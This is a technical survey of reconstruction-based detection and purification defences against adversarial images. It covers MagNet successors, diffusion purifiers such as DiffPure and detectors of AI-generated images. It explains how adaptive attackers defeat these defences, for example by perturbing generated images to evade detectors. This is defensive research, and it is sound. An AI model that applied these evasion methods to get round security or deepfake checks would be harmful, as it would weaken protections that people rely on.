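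The system isn't safe just because some undetected attacks turn the image into one of the target class. The share that did so was lower for attackers with full access to the network, who are also the most likely to succeed. On SVHN, 79% of targeted attacks went undetected. Even if 70% of those had turned into the target digit, the rest, about 24% of all attempts, would still have been adversarial. An attacker can also look through the results and submit only the images that still look like the original.

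On CIFAR-10, the claim mostly failed. Qin and colleagues picked one favourable example per class, with a perturbation limit of 25/255 instead of the usual 8/255, and the features of the target class are visible in these examples. But they acknowledge that attacked images don't reliably resemble the target class, although they are harder to identify than clean ones.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) partly supports this. People failed to classify much of the attacked CIFAR-10 data that fooled a classifier with record robustness, so limiting the perturbation's norm doesn't guarantee that the original object stays recognisable. But an unrecognisable picture still isn't a picture of the target class, so a detector that lets it through with a definite label has made a mistake.

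### Larger and busier images

Two problems make the method hard to use on ordinary photographs. Pictures with the same content, such as two photographs of the same dog in different light, can be far apart in L2 distance. A description of a dog also contains no information about the sofa behind it, so Qin and colleagues themselves call it misguided to reconstruct a whole ImageNet picture from one class.

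By 2020, they no longer considered the distance threshold sufficient, even on small images. They gave the network extra capsules for the background and added two checks. One flags an input if another class's capsule reconstructs it better than the predicted class's does. The other flags it if the network classifies the reconstruction differently from the input. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, attacks aimed at the whole system fooled the classifier and went undetected 28.9% of the time, compared with about 98% for two rival detectors. But these attacks fooled the classifier only 46.8% of the time, so about six in ten of the successful ones escaped detection.

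*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the capsules and the L2 distance. Its detector, ContraNet, takes low-level features such as colour and texture from the input and combines them with the predicted label to generate a new image. It then compares this image with the input, partly using a network trained to judge whether they match. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, and at a false positive rate of 5%, ContraNet caught 92.6% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 (MagNet caught 76.7%) and 97.8% on road signs (MagNet caught 44.3%).

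When Yang and colleagues attacked ContraNet with full knowledge of it, they too saw images drift towards the target class as the perturbation grew, an effect they call "self-defeat". Their examples run up to a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the original. It would be surprising if images kept their meaning at that strength. The effect matters for security only if it appears while the perturbation is still hard to see.

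They also assume that nobody has tampered with the classifier's training, which excludes backdoors. In principle, comparing an image with its predicted class should expose a trigger, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" doesn't look like a speed-limit sign. But the reconstruction network must be trained on clean data, and in a backdoored capsule network it wouldn't be, because the capsule network learns to classify and to reconstruct from the same images.

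For scenes with many objects, *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) generates the whole scene from a map that assigns a class to every pixel. An attack makes the map completely wrong, so the generated scene is badly distorted. Generating the whole scene removes the difficulty with backgrounds, but the detector's last stage learns from examples of attacks.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models that caption images. The model writes a caption, an image generator creates a new image from it, and other networks compare the content of the two images. Because the new image shares only its subject with the input, subtracting one from the other would reveal nothing about the perturbation. On test sets that were half clean and half attacked, MirrorCheck classified 95% to 98% of images correctly for one captioning model, UniDiffuser, but only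 about 67% for another, MiniGPT-4, where several other methods reached 85%. Fares and colleagues also chose the threshold using attacked images, which a defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

Their test against an attacker who knew the whole system gave detection accuracies above 98% with seven or more comparison networks. It used only ten pairs of images and targets. A detector that misses a quarter of all attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, so the test can't rule out a substantial failure rate.

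## Recovering the perturbation and reading what it contains

Class-conditional reconstruction can leave a residual that looks nothing like the perturbation. Other researchers try to recover and study the attacker's actual perturbation. If perturbations contain information that ordinary noise lacks, and it remains after reconstruction, a detector could use it to tell an attack from benign noise of the same size.

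### Universal perturbations outweigh the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked whether the image or the perturbation determines a classifier's response to an attacked image. They gave a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the logits of all the classes each time. They then measured how closely the logits for the sum followed those for each part.

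Their measure is the Pearson correlation coefficient. For two lists of numbers u and v, with averages ū and v̄, it is

PCC(u, v) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

The coefficient is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Here is an invented example with four classes:

| Input | Cat | Dog | Car | Boat |
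|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Perturbation alone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The averages are 3, 3 and 4. Subtracting them leaves (6, 0, −3, −3) for the image, (0, 0, −3, 3) for the perturbation and (0, −1, −3, 4) for the sum. The correlations are:

- perturbation and sum: (0 + 0 + 9 + 12) / √(18 × 26) ≈ 0.97
- image and sum: (0 + 0 + 9 − 12) / √(54 × 26) ≈ −0.08

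The network responds to the attacked image almost as if it had received only the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues first checked the method on sums of two ordinary photographs. In one example, the sum's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with the first photograph's logits and 0.19 with the second's, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". They then tried 1,000 random pairs. In 445 of these, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs, and 96% of the time it was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's.

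With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the logits for the sum of image and noise had a correlation of 0.91 with the logits for the image alone. With a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion", the logits for the sum followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images act like noise added to them. Untargeted universal perturbations also influenced the logits more than the image did, but less strongly than the targeted one.

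If the image is only background, an attacker should be able to compute a universal perturbation on almost any set of photographs. Perturbations computed on unrelated photo collections did work nearly as well as those computed on ImageNet, the network's own training data. Blank white images and pure Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds, so the comparison with noise isn't exact.

The finding does not hold for perturbations made for a single image. Their logits correlated only weakly with those of the sum, much like those of Gaussian noise, and the image's logits remained the stronger influence even though the label changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its own image, and they acknowledge that this breaks their method's assumption that the image and the perturbation are independent. Most attacks in tests of MagNet and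 its successors are of this kind, so an ordinary classifier might be unable to tell even a perfect residual from noise.

### Class information in single-image perturbations

A perturbation that a classifier treats as noise can still contain information about a class. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared universal and single-image perturbations made with the same attack, PGD, on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The universal ones were easier for people to interpret. When magnified, they showed birds and the heads of cats and dogs, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective. They still partly worked when shifted sideways. The single-image perturbations looked like static, and shifting them by more than eight pixels reduced their success to chance.

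Park and colleagues then measured how much each kind reveals about the classes, using an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues devised in 2019:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class at random.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network output the target class.
3. Label the image with the target class, although it still looks like the original.
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

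In the new training set, only the perturbations connect the images to their labels. A network that learned nothing from them would score about 10%. The new network scored 74.5% with single-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, so the single-image perturbations, which look like static, contain far more class information. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, because the new network learned from thousands of perturbations, each still attached to its image, while their classifier was given one perturbation in isolation.

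In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) made some of this information visible by averaging. For each of 200 photographs from 20 classes, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, made by attacking ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph on each of 270 networks. They then tested whether another network could identify the photograph's class from the perturbation alone. Its accuracy was 5.5% on BIM perturbations from a single network, where chance was 5%, and 56% on the averages. People identified the class from the averages 80.7% of the time.

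In these untargeted attacks, the average usually looks like a negative of the original object. For example, a perturbation made for a photograph of a shark contains an inverted shark, which lowers the contrast of the features that networks use to recognise the shark. Targeted attacks more often add features of the target class.

A defender has only one perturbation per attacked image and so can't average in this way. A residual that looks like the inverted shark is also hard to interpret, because an autoencoder's own errors follow the outlines of the object too. The shape could come from an attack or from a poor reconstruction of a clean image of a shark.

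Visible shapes can also be misleading. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The patterns looked like buildings to people, but CLIP associated them with various unrelated concepts.

Some perturbations contain hardly any class information. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate attacks that use real but fragile features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. The copies should have learned much the same features but not the same quirks. The score is

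score = distance between the copies' average outputs for the clean and attacked image / typical distance for clean images of the two classes

Distance here means the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence used in MagNet. A score near 1 means the copies' outputs for the attacked image differ from their outputs for the original about as much as their outputs for a real image of the other class would. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly changes their outputs.

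Small perturbations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used features. The smallest perturbations are therefore the least likely to contain class information, and their residuals are the hardest to detect. Crawford and colleagues also made perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks. Only 3.9% of these still produced the target label after the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, compared with 95.1% of ordinary PGD attacks.

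### Estimating the perturbation with a denoiser

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoiser D to turn an attacked image x′ back into the clean image x. They estimated the perturbation as x′ − D(x′), the usual residual. Unlike MagNet's autoencoders, D was trained on attacked images. The training data paired 37,500 of them with their clean originals and covered three attacks against five networks.

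An ordinary denoiser tries only to make D(x′) match x pixel by pixel. The error in the estimated perturbation is then

[x′ − D(x′)] − [x′ − x] = x − D(x′)

which is also the error in the recovered image. An error that is negligible compared with a photograph can be large compared with a perturbation. A small remainder can also keep the attack working if it points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. With the ordinary denoiser, the classifier gave the recovered image the same label as the clean one only 42.8% of the time.

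Gong and colleagues therefore added two requirements about labels. The classifier f should respond to the recovered image as it does to the clean one, and to the clean image plus the estimated perturbation as it does to the attacked one. The loss is

L = ‖D(x′) − x‖₁ + λ [ CE(f(D(x′)), f(x)) + CE(f(x + x′ − D(x′)), f(x′)) ]

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for disagreement between two sets of class probabilities, and λ is 0.025. The first CE term is high if part of the attack remains in the image. The second is high if the estimate has lost the part that changes the label. During training, they also cropped the images and spliced pieces of different images together.

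The table compares three denoisers. Denoised smoothing is an earlier method that includes the first label requirement but not the second.

| Measure | Plain denoiser | Denoised smoothing | Both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pixel error (L2) | 9.3 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| Recovered image gets the clean label (%) | 42.8 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Clean image plus estimate gets the attacked label (%) | 72.0 | 72.5 | 80.4 |

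The plain denoiser has the smallest pixel error but leaves most attacks working. When Gong and colleagues removed the label requirements and kept the cropping and splicing, pixel error fell to 8.9, but agreement with clean labels also fell, to 47.6%. Most of the improvement in label agreement therefore comes from the label requirements.

Even the best estimates of the perturbation are inaccurate. In one test with PGD, the true perturbations had an average size of 20.6 and the estimates had an average error of 11.7, more than half as large. Yet adding the estimates to the clean images produced the same label as the attack 97.4% of the time. Gong and colleagues also tested estimates from attacks on one network against four others and fooled them 77.5% to 90% of the time. The denoiser evidently recovers much of what makes a perturbation effective, even against other networks, without recovering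 most of its pixels accurately.

The estimates were worse for unfamiliar attacks. Feature Attack makes a network's internal activations for one image resemble those for another. Against it, the estimates reproduced the attacked label 63.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the plain denoiser. When the attacker knew the denoiser, the figure was 57.1%, and the recovered image received the clean label only 36.3% of the time.

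Gong and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of attacked images, clean images and images with Gaussian noise. Denoising raised the classifier's overall accuracy from 63.1% to 89.1%. This is a good result for purification, but it doesn't show whether the noise estimated from a grainy photograph can be told apart from an estimated perturbation.

### Identifying the attack

Another way to test an estimate is to check what can still be learned from it. If a network can identify the attack from the true perturbation but not from the estimate, reconstruction has lost or obscured the details needed to identify it.

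*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) introduces REDRL, a system for distinguishing clean images from five kinds of attack. One network reconstructs the clean image, and a second examines the attacked image together with the residual. The first network has no skip connections, so that it doesn't copy the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, the second network had an accuracy of 57.5% when given only the attacked image, and 94.2% when also given either the true perturbation or the estimated one. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, its accuracy was 95.7% with the true perturbation and 85.5% with the estimate. The gap was largest for the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which produce small perturbations. For the L2 version, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 66.3%.

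The tie on CIFAR-10 could occur without perfect reconstruction, because REDRL trains both networks together and gives correct identification of the attack a hundred times the weight of pixel error in the loss. The first network can therefore learn to produce residuals that are easy to classify, whether or not they resemble the perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, the system identified one attack, DeepFool, more often from the estimate (75.3%) than from the true perturbation (64.0%).

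REDRL recognised clean images from their residuals with 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on Tiny ImageNet. But the test had no category for images with benign noise, which would be much harder to tell from attacks.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, estimated the perturbation with a method that needs no training. They compressed each attacked image as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, and subtracted the compressed version from the attacked image. A network then identified the attack and its strength from 17 possibilities. It scored 99.4% with the true perturbation and 85.1% with the JPEG residual. A more elaborate method, which reconstructs the image from a random sample of its pixels, gave 55.4%, about the same as using the attacked image itself.

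When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker versions of one attack, accuracy fell to 72.1% with the JPEG residual but remained at 97.2% with the true perturbation. They did not test attackers who try to disguise their method.

A perturbation also contains traces of the network that the attacker used to compute it. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to infer three properties of that network: its filter size, its activation function and the share of its weights set to zero. Each property had three possible values, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They estimated the perturbation with a denoiser, which they trained on true perturbations and then tuned together with the network that infers the properties.

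The table shows accuracy in per cent for all three studies.

| What the network had to identify | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation | Estimator trained on attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack type, CIFAR-10 | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | Yes |
| Attack type, Tiny ImageNet | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 | Yes |
| Attack type and strength, 17 options | 54.8 | 85.1 | 99.4 | No |
| Source network, FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 94.2 | 96.9 | Yes |
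| Source network, Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 35.4 | 64.5 | 96.7 | Yes |
| Source network, weak L2 PGD, Tiny ImageNet | 35.6 | 35.7 | 99.7 | Yes |

The gap in accuracy between estimated and true perturbations ranges from zero to 64 percentage points. It is small for FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel by the full permitted amount. In the last row, the true perturbation reveals the network's properties almost every time, but the estimate is hardly better than a guess. When Yao and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large, accuracy with the estimate rose to 88.8%. Even very small perturbations contain the information, but the denoiser can't separate it from the photograph.

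Three of the four estimators in these studies were trained on attacked images: the denoisers of Gong and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, and the reconstruction network in REDRL. The fourth, JPEG compression, needs no attacked images, but the network that interprets its residuals does. An autoencoder trained only on clean images has less information about perturbations, so its residuals probably contain less than these results suggest. Training on attacks also brings back the problem that MagNet was designed to avoid. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on unfamiliar attacks, even when they supplied the true perturbation. Accuracy carried over best between attacks that limit the same norm.

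### When different attackers produce the same perturbation

Even a perfectly recovered perturbation may not be enough to tell who made it or why. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by their beliefs about the classifier, the changes they can make and their goal. It proves that, for linear models, a single attack can't determine these, because for any choice of two, some choice of the third makes the observed attack the best one available.

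Suppose an attacker changes two pixels by (3, 4). The attacker may believe the classifier's weights are (3, 4) and face a limit of 5 on the L2 norm of the change. Or the attacker may believe the weights are (1, 1) but find the second pixel easier to change, with the constraint δ₁²/3 + δ₂²/4 ≤ 7. In both cases, the change (3, 4) raises the score most.

In experiments with linear models, Choi and colleagues found hypothetical attackers who reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often had very different properties from the real attacker. With polynomial models, where the best attack depends on the input, they could usually infer the attacker's goals from many attacks and, on artificial data, the attacker's limits too. The attacker's beliefs about the classifier were still hard to infer, and observing 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000 did not help.

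A defender may not need to identify the attacker correctly. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the attacker they had inferred, using that attacker's inferred beliefs about the classifier, and obtained 89% to 100% of the improvement they got from knowing the real attacker. The improvement was often small, though, and SHERLOC received every clean input along with its exact perturbation. A defender who has only the attacked input would first have to estimate both.

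## Diffusion models as the reconstructor

The quality of a residual depends on how well the reconstructor models clean images, and MagNet's tiny autoencoders captured little structure beyond small patches. Diffusion models, the networks behind most current image generators, model images well enough to turn pure noise into a convincing photograph. They are trained to predict the Gaussian noise added to clean images, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to obscure the image completely. To generate a picture, they start from noise and remove a little of it at a time.

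Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

Here xₐ is the attacked image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and t\* is the chosen step, between 0 and 1. The number α(t\*) falls from 1 at step 0 to almost 0 at step 1, so a later step keeps less of the image. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

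### Choosing the step

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t\* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. After correcting for the 0.95 scaling, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, while the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8.

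If t\* is too small, the perturbation survives, and if it is too large, the model replaces so much of the image that its class may change, for example from cat to dog. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t\* grew, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The best step also depended on the type of attack, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that a defender without attacked images can't properly tune such settings.

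Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between clean and attacked images never increases as noise accumulates. The same proof applies to any two sets of images, such as cats and dogs, so it doesn't guarantee that the perturbation disappears before the content does. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but the bound is never smaller than the perturbation. This theorem explains why t\* should be small but doesn't show that purification helps.

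The noise also hides perturbations less well than its size suggests. Suppose a perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 steps. After DiffPure's scaling, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 3.3, while the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so anyone who knew the perturbation's direction could still detect it easily. DiffPure therefore depends on the diffusion model removing the perturbation as noise rather than restoring it as content, and an attacker who knows the model can search for perturbations that it restores.

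### From purification to detection

As in MagNet, a defender with a purifier can compare the input with its reconstruction, or compare the classifier's outputs for the two.

*DiffDefense* (2023) uses reconstruction error to detect attacked images. Clean images had much smaller errors than attacked ones after the same number of iterations. The error alone gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 for FGSM, PGD and several other attacks, but less than 0.99 for two others.

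That result may not carry over to detailed photographs, because diffusion models also change clean content. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, measured how closely purified ImageNet pictures matched the originals. DiffPure's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 25.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13.5 pixel steps. The error was about 4.6 steps for an autoencoder they trained on attacked images. A perturbation of 4 or 8 steps would be a minor part of DiffPure's residual. Most of the rest would come from the model redrawing fine detail such as fur and foliage.

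Unusual but harmless pictures could also be mistaken for attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Chen and Lu explain that classifiers usually train on images with altered colours, while diffusion models usually don't, so a purifier pulls an oddly coloured picture towards its own training data. This would leave a large residual even without an attack.

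Comparing labels has the same problem. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez et al., 2025) reports that a classifier labelled 95.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly without DiffPure and 90.0% with it. The labels with and without DiffPure must therefore differ for at least 5.8% of clean images, so a detector that flagged every difference would have at least that false positive rate. On CIFAR-100, the minimum is 19%. DiffPure is also random. When Collaert and colleagues ran each clean CIFAR-10 image through it ten times, the classifier labelled only 73.7% of the images correctly all ten times.

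Comparing outputs may not require a diffusion model. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for medical scans that adds Gaussian noise and runs the classifier again. The prediction for a clean scan should barely change, while the prediction for an attacked one should return towards the original class.

### A detector trained on reconstructions

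Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, built a detector that classifies the reconstructed image instead of measuring the residual. They used DDIM, a deterministic kind of diffusion, to convert each image into a matching noise pattern and back. They did this to 10,000 clean images and 10,000 successfully attacked ones, then trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the two sets of reconstructions apart. The reconstructions don't have to be good, as long as attacked images come out differently from clean ones.

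On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.997 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 0.990 against PGD. The next table gives some of the ImageNet results.

| Attack | Limit per pixel | AUROC | Attacks caught (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1/255 | 0.991 | 95.0 | 8.7 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 1.000 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 0.997 | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | none | 0.959 | 90.1 | 12.4 |

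These are strong results for perturbations as small as 1/255, although a false-positive rate of 9% or 12% on clean images would be too high for most services. The detector is also slow. With the default 1,000 reverse steps, it classified 93% of images correctly in the weakest PGD test, but with 250 steps its accuracy was at chance and it flagged 92% of the clean images.

Lorenz and colleagues report that the detector transfers very poorly to attacks it hasn't trained on. They also concede that an attacker could evade a fixed detector like this one. None of the clean images contained added benign noise.

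Collaert and colleagues use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. They train a network on pairs of attacked and clean images to predict the velocity along a straight line from the attacked image to the clean one. At the start of the line, the velocity is the network's estimate of the clean image minus the attacked image, which is the residual with its sign reversed. Their detector flags an input if this velocity is large. This is MagNet's error detector with a much better reconstructor that was trained on attacks. It detected PGD attacks almost perfectly, but a rival detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself mostly did better on the smaller Carlini–Wagner perturbations. In both cases the attacker didn't know about the detector.

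### How DiffPure's robustness shrank

In DiffPure's original tests, the attacker knew the whole defence. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable classifier with adversarial training. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, they reported 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for the best competitor. DiffPure held up against several kinds of attack, though it had not been trained on any.

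But an attacker who knows a defence must still calculate how to exploit it. DiffPure runs its network many times in a row, and storing every step for an exact gradient takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues' attack recomputed the steps with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim found that the solver's errors weakened the attack. Under an attack with more reliable gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8%, far below that of adversarial training. The accuracy of GDMP, a variant that keeps the purified image close to the input, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

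Later tests lowered the figure again. Collaert and colleagues used a stronger attack and submitted each attacked image ten times, because an attacker can keep trying against a random defence. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that removed randomness as an obstacle to the attacker. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure against smooth perturbations, which resemble natural image content and are not bound by the usual per-pixel limit.

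| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Attacked images labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.8 |
| Collaert and colleagues, average over ten tries | 40.6 |
| Collaert and colleagues, correct on all ten tries | 17.7 |
| Randomness controlled | 16.8 |
| *TARO*, smooth perturbations | 0.0 |

Much of DiffPure's protection evidently came from its randomness. Nie and colleagues had already found that accuracy on attacked images dropped from 70.6% to 39.9% when they removed the noise deterministically.

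The newer purifiers are somewhat better. In the test with smooth perturbations, *TARO*'s method kept substantially more accuracy than DiffPure. The FlowPure version trained on Gaussian noise reached 43.1% accuracy on average and 21.9% over ten tries. But Collaert and colleagues say that no purifier they tested is practical against an attacker with full access. With the FlowPure version trained on PGD attacks, accuracy on attacked images was 92.2% when the attacker didn't know about the purifier and 1.2% when the attacker did.

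Collaert and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who don't know about the purifier, because real attackers rarely have full access. The argument has some merit, but many of these defences use diffusion models that anyone can download, so an attacker who merely suspects a purifier can practise on the same model. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet without access to the model it used.

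Robustness measurements remain unreliable. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another purifier, notes that the solver-based gradients are inexact and still uses them where exact ones are too demanding to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers exact gradients with constant memory use and warns that approximate ones can overstate robustness. The computation required is also an obstacle. One small test in *Keep It Real* (2025), on 64 correctly classified images, occupied two data-centre processors for two days and found a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, or nine images.

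Even a careful evaluation can stop its attack too early to measure the full damage. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages as AI agents see them. When the attack ran longer on 20 shopping pages, accuracy fell by a further 15 percentage points with one purifier and a further 2.5 with a second.

### Recognising generated images

Researchers have tested reconstruction error far more widely for telling AI-generated images from real photographs than for detecting adversarial or backdoor inputs. Detectors of AI-generated images reverse the test and flag images that the model reproduces too well.

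*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) explains why this works for latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code and then decode it into an image. The matching autoencoder has a code that closely fits a generated image because its decoder produced that image, but there may be no code that exactly reproduces a real photograph. Geometrically, real photographs lie slightly off the surface that contains the model's generated images.

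Three detectors show the range of designs. DIRE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, reconstructs the image with DDIM and gives the absolute residual to a trained classifier. LaRE² adds noise to the image's compressed code and measures how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise. AEROBLADE runs only the autoencoder, measures the reconstruction error with a network that approximates human judgements of similarity, and applies a threshold to that error.

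AEROBLADE is easier to evade than MagNet because it flags small residuals instead of large ones. An attacker facing MagNet must fool a classifier while keeping the residual small, whereas someone who wants a generated image to pass AEROBLADE only has to make the residual larger, which most changes to an image do.

### Robust in 2025, fragile in 2026

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, concluded that diffusion reconstruction makes detectors more robust. They used three collections of real photographs and two of generated images, mainly of faces. PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of two ordinary classifiers from nearly 100% to zero on all five collections. Under attack, the reconstruction-based detector DIRE had an accuracy of 81% to 99.7% on four collections and 39% on the fifth. After adversarial training, it scored at least 99.9% on all five.

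Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, found the opposite. They tested DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE on ImageNet photographs and on images from four generators, with perturbations of up to 8/255. When the attacker knew the detector, accuracy was close to zero for all three. When the attacker knew neither the detector's method nor the generator it had been trained on, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about chance, because the detectors tended to put every image in the same category. After adversarial training, DIRE's accuracy was 0% to 3.4%.

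Demchenko and colleagues tested AEROBLADE and two later detectors that also work without a trained classifier. They altered only the generated images and didn't tailor the changes to any detector, so all three received the same images. Changes of 3/255 or 4/255 generally lowered the AUROC to 0.5 or below. The effect carried over between autoencoders and persisted after JPEG compression and blurring. The test used only 300 generated images and 100 real ones, but the pattern was consistent.

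An AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered images had larger errors than real photographs. A defender could flag errors that are too large as well as too small, but an attacker could then stop altering an image once its error matched that of a typical photograph. One detector's optional second score, which is based on the diffusion model itself, became more reliable as the changes grew. This suggests that changes made to evade detection by one kind of reconstruction can leave traces in another.

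The 2025 and 2026 results most likely conflict because only one set of attacks took the reconstruction into account. In their published training procedure, Sun and colleagues compute each perturbation on the detector's classifier as if it received the image directly, and run the diffusion model only afterwards. If they also tested this way, their attacker knew the classifier but ignored the reconstruction, even though they call the attacks white-box. Jiang and colleagues included the reconstruction when they computed the perturbations. Accuracy collapsed even though they used the same type of solver-based gradient that had made DiffPure look stronger than it was.

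Some of the 2025 results support this explanation, because the attack made the adversarially trained version of DIRE more accurate, which an attack aimed at the whole detector shouldn't do. Its accuracy rose from 25.6% to 40.5% on one collection of selfies that DIRE hadn't trained on, and from 57.0% to 99.4% on a collection of non-face images.

The test images probably matter too. Faces resemble each other much more than ImageNet photographs do, and Sun and colleagues found that the differences DIRE relies on were less clear in images other than faces. Each of their face collections also contained only real or only generated images, so a detector biased towards one answer could get a perfect score on some of them.

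Jiang and colleagues attribute the fragility to a weak residual. They measured how much an attack changed the residual, relative to the residual's original size. This ratio was about 0.9 for DIRE and lower for LaRE². LaRE² also gained more from adversarial training, after which it reached 90% on images from one generator but only 23% to 39% on images from the other three.

Purifying the images first didn't restore the detectors' accuracy, which mostly stayed near 50% on attacked images. On unattacked images, accuracy fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. A purified photograph is partly generated by a diffusion model, so it no longer has the small errors that marked it as real. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns of the same problem with fake speech, where a purifier that makes the words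 easier to recognise can remove the evidence that a machine produced them.

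## How NoiSec classifies the residual to catch both attacks

Even with stronger reconstruction models, the size of the residual is not a dependable sign of an attack. NoiSec, which Shahriar and colleagues presented at the security conference ESORICS in 2025, keeps an ordinary autoencoder but changes how the residual is analyzed. It feeds the residual to the target classifier as if it were an image and measures how the classifier's internal features respond. If adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers activate those features and benign noise doesn't, one detector can catch both attacks, even when the benign noise is just as large.

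### From residual to anomaly score

The defender prepares NoiSec with clean inputs only:

1. Train a denoising autoencoder.
2. Use it to compute the residuals of clean inputs.
3. Feed these residuals to the target classifier and record the activations in its penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. These activations are the noise features.
4. Fit a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to the noise features, and choose a threshold for its anomaly score.

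NoiSec runs each new input through the same autoencoder, subtraction and classifier, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold. This takes one pass through the autoencoder and one extra pass through the classifier, far less computation than a diffusion model needs.

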